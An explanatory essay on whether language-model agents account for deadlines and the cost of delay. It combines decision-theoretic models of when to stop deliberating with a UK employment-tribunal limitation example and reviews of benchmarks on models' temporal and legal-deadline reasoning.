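# Do language-model agents account for deadlines and the cost of delay?

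## What delay costs and what it means for an agent to account for it

A language-model agent takes time to reason, look things up and ask its user questions before it acts or answers. People also take time to follow its advice. In the meantime, some options get worse or disappear.

Suppose an employer in London dismisses a worker without notice on Friday 4 September 2026. On Monday 30 November the worker asks an agent whether a claim for unfair dismissal would be strong. The agent goes through the dismissal letter, weighs the employer's reasons, and checks that the worker has two years' service, which the UK government's guidance *Unfair dismissal rights* gives as the qualifying period for dismissals before 2027. It assesses the merits correctly and suggests waiting for the result of the internal appeal. But the worker has only three months less a day from the dismissal to notify Acas, the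 public conciliation service, and that time runs out at 11:59pm on Thursday 3 December. Acas' *Employment tribunal time limits* warns that an internal appeal does not change the limit. A judge may accept a late claim, but tribunals enforce the limits strictly in most cases, so by Friday the agent's analysis, though still accurate, is of almost no use to the worker.

The agent left out the delay cost, which is the expected value lost by acting later instead of now. The worker had a window, a period in which an action is still possible or still worth taking, which closes at a deadline. Here the window was a limitation period, the time the law allows for bringing a claim, after which the law normally bars it. An agent that accounted for delay would have begun its answer by advising the worker to notify Acas that day, since only the work on the merits could wait. Notifying Acas within the limit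 pauses the clock during conciliation, which can now last up to 12 weeks according to *Employment Tribunal Time Limits to Increase*, by the law firm Thompsons. The worker then has at least a month to file the claim.

### How an agent learns what time it is

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own steps and tool use while carrying out a task. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. Software around the model, called the harness, makes this loop possible by passing text to the model, carrying out the tool calls it requests and keeping a record of the session. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, defines an agent as a language model embedded in a harness. Including the harness matters here because it determines what information about time the model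 receives.

The model has no internal clock and only reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. As Garikaparthi (2026) writes in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, it "observes tokens, not elapsed time". Training data contain plenty about how long tasks take people, and a prompt can include a timestamp, but the model has no access to its own speed or to the number of seconds since it began to write. Two hundred tokens of code might take four seconds to generate on a data-centre chip and twenty on a home computer, and the text would be the same.

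The model does not run between messages. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes two ways it could still estimate the time. When a new message arrives, the model can look for time markers in it or guess from the message's length. While writing, it could divide the number of tokens it has produced by its writing speed, if it knew that speed.

An agent gets information about wall-clock time (time measured by a clock rather than in turns or tokens) either by calling a tool that reads a clock or from cues in its input, such as a timestamp, a countdown or a remark about urgency. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Anthropic's apps supply the date at the start of every conversation. Those prompts do not apply to the programming interface through which other companies build agents, so developers using it have to provide the date or a clock themselves. A date given only at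 the start will be wrong if the user returns to the same conversation a month later.

### Four shapes of delay cost

Horvitz and Seiver (2013), in *Time-Critical Action*, who worked on decisions about transporting injured patients, give delay cost an exact form. Let u(A, H, t) be the value of the outcome if someone takes action A at time t while the world is in state H, and let p(H | E) be the probability of that state given the evidence E. The value of the best available action at time t is

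V(t) = max over A of Σ p(H | E) · u(A, H, t), summed over the states H,

and the cost of waiting from now until t is V(now) − V(t).

Suppose the London worker has an even chance of winning £12,000, ignoring legal costs. V is £6,000 on Monday and still £6,000 on Thursday afternoon, so waiting until then costs nothing. If a judge would admit a late claim one time in twenty, V falls to £300 on Friday, and waiting from Monday to Friday costs £5,700.

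The formula holds the evidence fixed, so it measures only what is lost by waiting. What the agent might learn in the meantime is measured separately as the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning or thinking more before making it. The agent can decide when to stop thinking by comparing the two. The formula also assumes that people will choose the best action when they act. Horvitz and Seiver have a second version for cases where they may not, which averages over the actions people are likely to take after the delay, including mistakes.

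The cost of delay takes different shapes, which are easiest to see on a graph of the value of acting against the time of action.

When a task has a hard deadline, delay costs nothing until the deadline passes, and then the work loses all its value. If a job application closes at noon on Friday, applying on Tuesday is no better than applying on Thursday, but applying at 12:01 on Friday is useless. An agent that knows the deadline can use the time before it for research, provided it leaves a safety margin.

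A limitation period has the same cliff, but the agent is not given the date. It has to work the date out from the anchor event (the event from which the period is counted), the length of the period and any pauses, and it can get each of these wrong. In an unfair dismissal claim, the anchor event is the last day of the notice period, or the day of dismissal if the employer gave no notice. In a discrimination claim, it is the last act of discrimination in the claim. The length changed in 2026, and most periods that start on or after 1 October of that year run for six months less a day. So the London worker, dismissed without notice on 4 September, has until 3 December. If the employer had given four weeks' notice that day, the job would have ended on 2 October and the period would run until 1 April 2027.

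An agent that has not asked about notice cannot tell which of these two situations it is in. It faces what Horvitz and Seiver call an uncertain deadline, a probability distribution over possible dates, so the claim's expected value falls in two steps rather than all at once. If both dates are equally likely, the claim is worth £6,000 until 3 December, about half that until 1 April, and very little afterwards. Asking the user one question settles which date applies, but the agent doesn't need to ask if it acts before 3 December.

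A decaying option is a choice whose value falls gradually. A second-hand phone worth £400 that loses 4% of its value each month will fetch £384 after one month and about £245 after a year, with the monthly loss shrinking as the price falls. This is exponential decay. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013) uses it as one of two formulas for losses from delay; the other is a straight line, with the same amount lost in every unit of time. An agent dealing with a decaying option needs to know the rate of loss, because there is no deadline to look up. Evidence decays too, so Thompsons advise that gathering it when an incident happens is as important as ever, even with the longer tribunal limits.

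A running cost grows until somebody stops it. When a pipe bursts, for example, the total loss climbs until someone closes the valve. The owner of the phone can lose no more than £400, but the leak has no obvious limit. In medicine, Horvitz and Rutledge measured running costs in micromorts per second of delay, where a micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. The loss often accelerates as well, since the first hour of a leak soaks the carpet and the sixth may bring down the ceiling below. Horvitz and Seiver point out that in such cases the cost of further delay depends on how long the process has already been running. The agent therefore can't estimate the cost of the next hour without knowing when the trouble began.

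Project managers sort work in much the same way. *Triage Tables* (2021), a chart for teams deciding what to do next, has curves for delay costs that are critical and immediate, that jump after a fixed date, and that start shallow, accelerate and level out. A fourth class, "intangible", covers costs that may be significant but arrive much later, if they arrive at all. Backing up a laptop would fit this class. An agent that looked only a few days ahead would always estimate the cost of postponing the backup as zero.

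### Four abilities

To account for costs like these, an agent has to know how much time has passed or remains, notice that the time to act is limited, estimate what delay costs, and change what it does as a result. Most experiments test one or two of these abilities, and the evidence suggests that an agent that has one doesn't necessarily have the others.

Even keeping track of time involves several separate skills. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents can work for a requested length of time, predict how long a task will take them, and judge afterwards how long it took. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was good at the first, typically missing the requested time by a factor of only 1.18. But when it was given the same 222 tasks with no set duration, its predictions of its own running time were typically off by a factor of 2.9.

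An agent shows that it has noticed a window by bringing it up without being asked. The London worker asked about the strength of a claim and never mentioned a deadline. A model may state the tribunal limit correctly when someone asks for it and still leave it out of an answer about the merits. Some windows are also obscure. In certain dismissal cases, a worker can apply within seven days for "interim relief", which is meant to prevent financial difficulty, and few people would know to ask about it. A test that states the deadline in the prompt cannot measure whether an agent would notice it.

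An agent needs to estimate the cost of delay to know how much weight to give the window. One agent might mention the limitation period only in its last line, as a routine caution, when the user has three days left to claim thousands of pounds. Another might press a user to hurry a decision that could wait a year at no loss. Both agents have noticed the window but misjudged the cost of delay.

The clearest experimental evidence is for failure at the last step, acting on the knowledge. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Mary, who books a health check for 6 May, saves notes on fasting and documents, and returns to the conversation on 5 June to ask how to plan her evening. Four models, all given the current date, produced 346 answers to questions of this kind. In 342 of them, the visible reasoning stated that the appointment had passed, yet 116 answers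 noted this in the reasoning and then told the user to prepare for the appointment anyway. Two of the models produced 111 of those errors and a third, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, produced none, so not all language models make this error. The setup also encouraged it, because the saved notes included an old plan to rest tonight and resume preparing tomorrow.

Skill at the underlying task does not ensure that an agent will meet a deadline either. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of an OpenAI chat model negotiate a job offer. The models reached a deal at least 98% of the time when the number of turns was limited, but only 4% of the time when the limit was in seconds and announced once at the start. Reminding them of the remaining time at every turn raised the rate to 32%. This comparison alone does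 not show whether the reminders gave the models information they lacked or just made the deadline harder to ignore.

Timestamps alone do not ensure that language models account for elapsed time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) compared models' choices with people's judgements about when an assistant should look something up again because its earlier information might be out of date. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65% on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

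A met deadline also doesn't show that the agent accounted for it. An agent that ends every legal answer with "time limits may apply, so act promptly" will sometimes get a user to the tribunal in time, but it would have written the same sentence whether the user had three days left or three years.

### Two kinds of delay

An agent's own running time can cause delay. Without a time limit, the three agents in AgentTime had median running times of 6 to 13 minutes per task, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked them to work for set periods of up to 60 hours. Whether ten minutes matters depends on how the cost of delay changes over time. Ten minutes is negligible when a limitation period has months to run, but a leak that does £200 of damage an hour does about £33 of damage in that time. The shortest negotiations that Sehgal and colleagues ran lasted four minutes, at a simulated speaking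 rate of 150 words a minute. A typical message of 93 words took 37 seconds, so about six messages used up the time.

Questions to the user also cause delay, although the agent does not control how long the answer takes. An agent can write a question in seconds, but if it arrives at midnight, the user may not answer until morning. Anthropic trains its Claude models to pause in ambiguous situations instead of assuming, and reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones.

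The other kind of delay is the time a person lets pass because of an agent's advice. An agent can write "Wait for the outcome of your appeal" in a moment, but the worker who follows that advice could use up the rest of the limitation period. Advice to collect more documents first could have the same effect. The timer in the harness will show a fast answer, and the loss will appear only in what the person did, or failed to do, over the following days or months. Faster hardware shortens the agent's working time but doesn't reduce this delay.

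Reducing one kind of delay can also cause the other. Asking the London worker whether the employer gave notice takes the agent perhaps a minute, and the agent needs the reply to know whether the claim expires in three days or four months. An agent under pressure to answer quickly would be inclined to skip the question.

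## Theory: when further deliberation is worth the delay

Asking the London worker about notice takes a minute, while researching the merits could take a week and improve the worker's chances only a little. According to decision theory, an agent should keep thinking, searching or asking only while the expected gain is greater than the expected loss from the time it takes. When no further step meets that condition, the agent should act.

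### The stopping rule

Let V₀ be the expected value of acting now, with what the agent already knows. Let V₁ be the expected value of acting with what the agent will know after a further time t, assuming the delay does no harm. The value of information is V₁ − V₀.

With a hard deadline, the danger is that the window closes before the agent has finished. If that happens with probability p, and a late action is worth nothing, the agent should continue only if

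(1 − p) × V₁ > V₀, which is the same as p < (V₁ − V₀) / V₁.

If an option decays exponentially at a rate k, the agent should continue only if

V₁ × e^(−kt) > V₀, which is the same as kt < ln(V₁ / V₀).

If a second-hand phone loses 4% of its value each month, spending a month looking for a better buyer pays only if the search raises the price by more than about 4.2% over the phone's reduced value.

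Often the agent can stop at any moment, so it also has to decide how long to go on. Let V(t) be the value of acting on what it knows by time t, leaving aside any harm from delay, and let S(t) be the share of that value that survives the delay. For a hard deadline, S(t) is the probability that the window is still open. The agent wants the largest possible V(t) × S(t), and if the product has a peak it lies where

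V′(t) / V(t) = −S′(t) / S(t).

The left side is the percentage improvement per hour, and the right side is the percentage loss per hour. An agent usually learns more in the first hours of research than in later ones, so the left side tends to fall over time. The agent should stop when the left side falls to the level of the right. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem.

### A claim worth £50,000

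Suppose a claim pays £50,000 if it succeeds. If the claimant files today, the chance of winning is 0.50, so filing now is worth £25,000. Another week of research would raise the chance to 0.53 and the value to £26,500, but the limitation period has probability p of ending during that week. Waiting is therefore worth (1 − p) × £26,500, which is more than £25,000 only if p is below about 5.7%.

If p is 4%, waiting is worth £25,440, which is £440 more than filing now. The delay cost, calculated with the evidence unchanged, is 4% of £25,000, or £1,000. The research adds £1,500 in the 96% of cases where the claimant can still use it, an average of £1,440 across all cases.

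If p is 8%, waiting is worth £24,380, which is £620 less than filing now, so the agent should skip the research even though it is as good as before.

The agent only needs to know whether p is above or below 5.7%, and a rough estimate will often settle that. It may also be able to find out when the period ends. Suppose this takes ten minutes and gives a reliable answer. If p is 8%, the agent has an 8% chance of learning that the claimant must file now, which is worth £25,000, and a 92% chance of learning that there is time for the research, which is worth £26,500. The average is £26,380. Compared with filing now, checking the date first gains £1,380, while spending a week on the merits without checking would lose £620.

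The answer changes again if the claimant can amend the claim after filing it. If amendment is free and certain to succeed, the claimant can file today, do the research next week and add the results. Filing now is then worth £26,500 whatever p is, so waiting has no advantage. If there is only an even chance that the court will allow the amendment, filing now is worth £25,750, and the highest p at which waiting is worthwhile falls from 5.7% to about 2.8%. At a p of 4%, the claimant should therefore file first, although doing the research first was better when the claim couldn't be amended.

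| Course of action | p = 4% | p = 8% |
|---|---|---|
| File now, with no later changes | £25,000 | £25,000 |
| Research for a week, then file | £25,440 | £24,380 |
| File now, with an even chance of amending later | £25,750 | £25,750 |
| Check the date, then file or research | £26,440 | £26,380 |
| File now and amend later, with certainty | £26,500 | £26,500 |

### The value of computation

The idea that decision-makers should account for the time they spend thinking is older than language models. Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, credits the statistician I. J. Good with the earliest discussion of it. Good distinguished type I rationality, which ignores the time and effort that reasoning takes, from type II, which includes them. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later expressed this idea as a quantity that a program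 could estimate, the value of computation.

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies their definition to language models. An agent with beliefs b is considering a computation c, which would leave it with new beliefs b′. If U(a) is the utility of taking action a, then

VOC(c, b) = E[ max over a′ of E(U(a′) | b′) − max over a of E(U(a) | b) ] − cost(c).

The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the best available action minus the cost, which is usually time or energy. The agent picks the computation with the highest value, and if none has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats stopping as one of the choices, with a value of zero.

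Whether an agent accounts for delay depends on what its cost term includes. If the term is a fixed amount per token, the agent will think equally long about a claim that expires on Thursday and one that expires in three years. It would use tokens economically without accounting for the user's deadline.

The formula also implies that a thought has no value before acting if it cannot change the action. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, used this to save time in the board game Othello. (The paper dates from 1990 and Horvitz and Rutledge's from 1991; 2013 is the year of the online copies.) Suppose the best move found so far has value α, and further study of a different move would give that move a new value x with probability density p(x). The expected benefit of the study is

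∫ p(x) × (x − α) dx, taken over values of x greater than α.

Outcomes in which the other move stays below α contribute nothing, because the program would play the same move anyway. Russell's program kept running the computation with the highest net value until no computation had a positive net value, and then moved. It won six of eight games against a standard search that looked six moves ahead, and it examined about one-sixtieth as many positions (76,371 versus 4,640,323). Eight games are too few to measure its playing strength exactly.

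For the London worker, if every plausible finding about the merits would still lead to the advice "notify Acas today", none of those findings is worth waiting for. The research may still be useful later, when the worker decides how to argue the case or whether to settle.

### What happens as urgency rises

Horvitz and Rutledge built the comparison into Protos, an experimental system for urgent medical decisions. At each step, Protos estimated whether a little more computation was worth the delay, and it recommended a treatment when it estimated that it wasn't. In one case, a patient with very low blood pressure and a racing heart had either heart failure, which calls for removing fluid, or a low blood volume, which calls for adding it. The wrong treatment would endanger the patient's life.

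Under the default settings, the value of treating heart failure decayed by about 0.1% a second. Protos computed for 115 seconds and proved that heart failure was the right diagnosis to treat. Horvitz and Rutledge then lowered the patient's blood pressure, which raised the decay rate eightfold. This time, Protos made the same recommendation after 30 seconds, before completing the proof. At the faster rate, treatment would have kept about 79% of its initial value after 30 seconds but only 40% after 115.

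Urgency can change which method is best, as well as when to stop. Horvitz describes a patient in intensive care and two ways of estimating the probability of a condition. One improves quickly at first and then slows down, while the other starts slowly but ends up more precise. Multiplying the value of each estimate by a factor that shrinks with time gives a curve that rises to a peak and then falls, even though the estimate keeps getting more precise. When the patient has some time, the slower method has the higher peak. If the patient's oxygen drops, the quick method becomes the better choice, and in an extreme emergency a stored rule that needs almost no computation is better than both. Horvitz drew these curves as illustrations, not from measurements, but they explain why a crude default can be the rational choice.

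Horvitz and Rutledge found, however, that faster decay sometimes made Protos deliberate for longer. As a treatment loses value, the probability of disease needed to justify it rises. This rising threshold can stay within the range of probabilities that the system is still trying to narrow, so the decision remains open and further computation continues to look useful.

Horvitz and Rutledge also found a weakness in judging one step at a time. An unlucky agent can conclude several times in a row that a little more computation is worthwhile, while the expected value of acting keeps falling. The estimated value of the next step can also drop to zero and later become positive again, so an agent that stops at the first zero may stop too soon. They responded by having the system look two or more steps ahead. A language-model agent that repeatedly runs "one more search" can make the same error if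 it never adds up the delays.

### Deadlines at an unknown time

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian derived the best policy for several kinds of time pressure. Their agent has a set of methods, each with a known running time t and expected quality q. If the deadline is known, the agent should run the single method with the highest q among those that finish in time. If each unit of delay lowers the result's value by a constant c, it should run the method with the highest q − ct.

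When an agent doesn't know when its deadline will fall, it often does better to run several methods in order, starting with a quick, rough one, so that it has an answer to use if time runs out. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail-sorting machine that had to read each address before the next letter arrived. A well-chosen sequence of methods did about 7% better than the best single method at the arrival rate that suited both best, and its lead grew as arrival times became less predictable. Dean and Boddy (1988) had already argued that planning needs such algorithms, which compute the best answer they can in the time they have.

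The arrival of the next letter signals to the mail sorter that its time is up. Russell and Subramanian also describe an agent that gets no such signal and is "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff", but they leave that case unsolved. An agent helping a user with a limitation period is usually in this second position, because nothing in the conversation changes on the day the period ends. Having a good draft ready is therefore not enough, and the agent has to get the user to act without waiting for a signal that time is up.

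Working out how best to divide time among plans can itself take too long. Shperberg, Coles and colleagues (2019), in *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, consider an agent with two unfinished plans that each need five more minutes of computation but expire in six. The agent should give all its time to one plan, because splitting it equally would make both fail. They proved that finding the best schedule in general is NP-hard, even with known deadlines, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They therefore looked for approximations that are quick to compute. Russell and Subramanian go further and argue that designers should look for the program that does best on average on a given machine, since no program can choose the ideal amount of thought for every decision.

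A language-model agent, too, could spend longer estimating the value of another search than the search would take. A reasonable approximation is for the agent to check quickly for deadlines and running costs at the start, and do the full comparison only if it finds any.

### When waiting is worth more

However, an agent in doubt should not rush an irreversible action when useful information is on its way.

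In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it. Development can't be undone if the area turns out to have been worth more untouched, so preserving it keeps the choice open. They showed that the benefits of developing now must cover the loss of that choice, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about business investment in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that can postpone a project holds something like a financial option, and investing uses it up, so the expected return must exceed the project's cost by at least the option's value.

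Suppose an employer offers £20,000 to settle a claim, and accepting the offer is final. A witness statement due next week will show the claim to be worth either £30,000 or £6,000, with equal probability. A claimant who waits can refuse the offer if the statement is favourable and accept it if not, which is worth £25,000 on average. Waiting is therefore worth £5,000 more on average than accepting today, even though the offer exceeds the claim's average value of £18,000.

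The employer might withdraw the offer in the meantime, with probability p. Withdrawal hurts the claimant only if the statement turns out badly, in which case they are left with £6,000 instead of £20,000. Waiting is worth £25,000 − £7,000 × p, which is more than £20,000 if p is below about 71%. In the filing example, a risk of 8% was already too high.

The main difference between the two cases is that the witness statement could reverse the decision to settle, while the research in the filing example improved a claim that was worth bringing anyway. Accepting a settlement ends the claim, and letting the limitation period run out usually does too, so Arrow and Fisher's argument favours waiting before settling but filing before the deadline. If the claimant could cancel the settlement within a fortnight, accepting today would be worth £25,000 whatever p was, and there would be no reason to wait,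 just as there was none when the claim could be amended.

Waiting has this kind of value only if the agent will learn something from it. If no witness statement is coming, postponing the settlement gains nothing and risks the offer. An agent that advises a user to "wait and see" should therefore say what the user is waiting for and when it will arrive.

An action can also come too early, even when the agent has nothing left to learn. Russell and Subramanian call the opposite of a deadline a "starter's pistol". Acting before it gains nothing, and an agent that submits a form before applications open may have to resubmit it.

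### When the world changes while the agent thinks

In the formulas so far, the value of an action falls with time but the problem stays the same. A burst pipe is different because the room keeps flooding while the agent deliberates. Computer scientists usually model a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. In each state, the agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state with a certain probability, and the agent receives a reward. In the standard version, the environment doesn't change while the agent is choosing.

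Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) remove that assumption in *Finding the Time to Think*. In their real-time version, the environment advances by one frame at fixed intervals. At each frame it applies the action the agent has submitted or, if there is none, a fallback, which is typically to do nothing. Earlier work by Simon Ramstedt and Chris Pal gave the agent exactly one frame to compute each action. Muppidi and colleagues treat that as a special case and let the agent choose the number of frames, k.

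If the agent always chooses the best k, the value of being in state s is

V(s) = max over k of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r₍ₖ₋₁₎ + γ^k V(sₖ) ],

where r₀ to r₍ₖ₋₁₎ are the rewards collected while the agent deliberates and carries out its plan, γ is a factor that gives later rewards less weight, and sₖ is the state the agent finds itself in afterwards. Muppidi and colleagues, who trained a small network to choose k, use the same equation with an average over the network's choices in place of the maximum. The equation has no separate charge for thinking time. Delay costs whatever happens to the environment in the meantime, which could be a great deal or nothing.

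While an agent is thinking, it is in effect choosing the fallback, which is whatever happens until it acts. Suppose a leaking pipe does £200 of damage an hour and an agent spends half an hour working out how to repair it. If the agent does nothing else in that time, the delay costs £100. If it first tells the user to close the valve, the leak stops and the same half-hour costs almost nothing. Muppidi and colleagues use this approach in their game-playing agents, which keep making quick moves while a slower search runs in the background.

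A plan also has to fit the situation at the time the agent carries it out. In the games where play continues during the search, the search simulates the quick moves the agent will make in the meantime, so it plans for the position that will exist when it finishes. This requires a perfect simulator of the game. An agent dealing with a leak or a failing server has no such simulator, so before acting on a long analysis it should check whether the situation has changed.

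### How an agent that weighs delay would behave

If an experimenter keeps the task the same but makes delay more harmful, an agent that weighs delay should usually deliberate less and switch to quicker methods. Because of the exceptions in Protos, experimenters have to judge this over many cases. The agent should also slow down again when delay does little harm. If it knows the deadline is a month away and more research would help, it should use the time. The word "urgent" in a message should make little difference if the facts show that nothing will be lost by waiting.

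The agent should also change the order of its work, first asking the questions whose answers could alter the next step. When a limitation period may be running, these usually include when the event that starts the period occurred. If a step takes little money or effort, is reversible, and stops a loss or preserves an opportunity, the agent should recommend it at once and continue the analysis afterwards. Before an irreversible step, it should wait for information that could change the decision, as long as the chance of losing the opportunity by waiting is low enough.

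Pairs of cases that differ in one fact can distinguish this behaviour from a fixed habit. In the £50,000 example without amendment, an agent that cannot check the date should recommend research when p is 4% and filing when p is 8%. If amendment is free and certain, it should recommend filing at both values of p. An agent that always hurries will get the 4% case without amendment wrong, and one that always researches will get the other three wrong.

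## Written tests of legal and other deadlines

An agent can't weigh the consequences of delay unless it knows whether the deadline has passed. Researchers can test this in writing by giving a model dated facts, asking whether there is still time, and checking the answer. Such a test can show whether the model compares times, counts days and applies legal rules correctly, but not whether an agent would hurry, because nothing gets worse while the model answers. Models that do well at one of these three tasks often do badly at another.

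### Comparing elapsed time with a stated limit

*Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (Marín, 2025) used the easiest version of the task. Each of its eight scenarios states a time limit and how much time has passed. In one, a hazardous-materials team must deploy within 20 minutes of an alert, and the alert went out 25 minutes ago, so the right answer is no. The deadline had passed in four of the eight scenarios. The models were small, with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

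With conversational prompts, three models got every scenario right: Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-3-mini. Two others, Jamba-1.5 and RWKV-6, always answered yes, even when the deadline had passed. When Marín switched to structured prompts that required a yes or a no, the first three models' scores fell by 25 to 62.5 percentage points. Marín concludes that the models had been matching familiar phrases rather than comparing times.

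With eight scenarios, a fall of 25 points is two fewer correct answers, and a fall of 62.5 points is five fewer. Marín changed the scoring along with the wording, extracting answers flexibly in the conversational version and strictly in the structured one, so some of the lost points may be correct answers in the wrong format. The models also had only 200 tokens for each answer. DeepSeek-R1, which lost the most points, tends to reason at length and may sometimes have reached the limit before answering.

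Some of the figures do not fit the design. A model that says yes to everything should score 50% on four open and four closed windows, but Marín reports 0% for Jamba and RWKV. Mamba-2.8B scores 45.5% overall and 41% on closed windows, but eight scenarios can produce only multiples of 12.5%, and four only multiples of 25%, unless each model answered more than once. Marín describes no repeated runs.

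One scenario also wrongly gives doctors only 30 minutes from the first symptoms of a stroke to use the clot-dissolving drug tPA, when standard practice allows about four and a half hours. The patient's symptoms began 25 minutes ago, so the answer is yes under either limit and the mistake doesn't affect the scores. If the symptoms had begun 40 minutes ago, the test would have marked a medically correct answer as wrong. The test measures whether a model can compare two numbers in a prompt and doesn't require knowledge of real time limits.

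Marín also fine-tuned five of the models on 200 synthetic examples with the time arithmetic written out. On the structured prompts, Llama-3.1-8B went from two correct answers to five, Qwen from five to seven, Mistral-7B from five to six, and DeepSeek from three to four. Phi-3-mini fell from six to four, which Marín attributes to training settings that were too aggressive for such a small model. The models' output was partly random, so a change of one answer means little. The training examples also asked the same kind of question as the test, so it is unclear whether the gains would carry over to other tasks.

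The data do not support Marín's broadest conclusion, that models trained to predict the next token cannot reliably learn to check time limits and need a separate mechanism for it. Three models of this type answered everything correctly in one format, four of five improved with a little training, and Marín did not build the proposed mechanism to test whether it would do better. Larger models trained in the same basic way make almost no errors on a harder task, counting the days between events in a court case.

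### Counting days and applying the law

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on real Chinese cases and statutes. One task asks how many calendar days passed between two events in a case and offers four possible answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 98% of 550 such questions right, although the prompt told it to reply with a single letter and no explanation.

Two other tasks require the model to apply a legal time limit to the facts. In one, the model decides whether a right, such as the right to cancel a contract, has passed its peremptory period, a fixed time after which the right itself ends. In the other, it decides whether the limitation period had run out when the plaintiff sued. Chinese limitation periods can restart, for example when a creditor demands payment, so the model also has to find any event that restarted the period. It can answer yes, no or "cannot determine".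 GPT-5.4 scored 59% on the 180 peremptory cases and 61% on the 109 limitation cases.

Li and colleagues then switched on thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table gives each score first without thinking, then with it. The limitation column uses the F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases, so it is not exactly a percentage of correct answers.

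| Model | Days between events | Peremptory period | Limitation period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.2 → 98.0 | 59.4 → 69.4 | 60.5 → 70.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.8 → 98.6 | 77.2 → 74.4 | 83.0 → 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 → 98.2 | 62.8 → 64.4 | 67.7 → 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7 → 77.6 | 62.2 → 57.2 | 77.1 → 69.4 |
| LegalOne-8B | 26.9 → 80.6 | 45.6 → 76.1 | 10.4 → 75.8 |

Thinking raised GPT-5.4's scores by about ten points on both legal tasks. It made Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, much better at counting days but worse at judging whether time had run out. On the peremptory cases, Gemini-3-Flash got only five fewer answers right out of 180, which could be chance. Its nine-point drop on the limitation cases is less likely to be.

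A cap of 8,000 tokens on each answer might explain part of the fall. Qwen3.5-9B hit the cap before answering in about 23% of the legal cases, and these counted as wrong. In the cases it finished, it scored 74% and 80% with thinking, higher than without, though those cases may also have been easier. Li and colleagues give no such breakdown for Gemini.

Without thinking, Qwen scored 35% on counting days, not far above the 25% that guessing would give, and 77% on limitation periods. Because it counted so badly, it probably wasn't working out the dates in the limitation questions. It could still have scored well on them by usually answering that the claim was in time, if most claims in the sample were.

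Li and colleagues also worked with legal experts to write prompts that tell a model to find the law that applied, the length of the period, its starting point and any interruptions, then compare the dates. With these prompts, Qwen performed about as well as it did in thinking mode, and its answers were 70% shorter on peremptory periods and 35% shorter on limitation periods. A short checklist may therefore be better than open-ended reasoning when the agent's own running time adds to the delay.

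### One UK deadline, step by step

For example, suppose an employer dismisses a worker without notice on Friday 14 March 2025. The worker notifies Acas on Monday 2 June, and on Monday 30 June receives a certificate saying that conciliation has ended. A model has to work through four steps to find the last day for filing an unfair dismissal claim under UK employment law.

1. The anchor event is the dismissal on 14 March.
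2. The law allows three months beginning with that day, so the period ends on 13 June. Simply adding three months gives 14 June, a day too late.
3. Section 207B of the Employment Rights Act 1996, in *Part XIII Miscellaneous*, stops the clock from the day after the worker notifies Acas until the day the certificate arrives. That is 28 days, from 3 June to 30 June, which moves the limit to 11 July.
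4. If the new limit falls less than a month after the certificate, the worker gets the whole month. One month after 30 June is 30 July, so the worker has until 30 July.

Thompsons' *in sequence* reports an Employment Appeal Tribunal ruling, *Luton Borough Council v Haque*, that the last two steps apply one after the other, not as alternatives. If the worker had notified Acas on 22 April and received the certificate on 20 May, going straight to step 4 would give a deadline of 20 June. Applying step 3 first gives 11 July, three weeks later. That is more than a month after the certificate, so step 4 does not change the deadline.

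If this worker had first notified Acas on Monday 16 June, three days after the period ended, the notification would not have paused or extended the time limit.

The three-month limit applies to the worker dismissed in March 2025 regardless of when they ask, because the longer limit covers only events on or after 1 October 2026. Acas gives a later starting date of 9 November for breach of contract claims in Scotland. According to an article on Mondaq, the change comes from section 152 and Schedule 12 of the Employment Rights Act 2025. The 12-week maximum for conciliation is also recent. Croner's *acas early conciliation time limits* gives a maximum of six weeks for people who notified Acas by 30 November 2025.

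A model needs to know which version of the law governs the facts. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested this with 312 questions on German statutes. Models answering from memory did very badly on provisions that had changed after their training ended. Web search helped unevenly, and it biased models towards the newest version of a law when an older one applied. The best method extracted the date of the facts and showed the model only the provisions in force on that date.

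A model that applies the new limit to a dismissal in September 2026 gives a UK worker a date three months too late, and the worker could lose the claim. The opposite mistake, applying the old three-month limit to a dismissal in November 2026, is less serious because it only makes the worker hurry unnecessarily.

The right period may also depend on who the other party is. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) uses the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks a model whether they have 30 days to appeal. The ordinary limit is 30 days, but it is 60 when a federal agency is a party. An answer of yes would rest on a real rule that doesn't apply. This mistake would be fairly harmless, because it would lead the person to appeal early.

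### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

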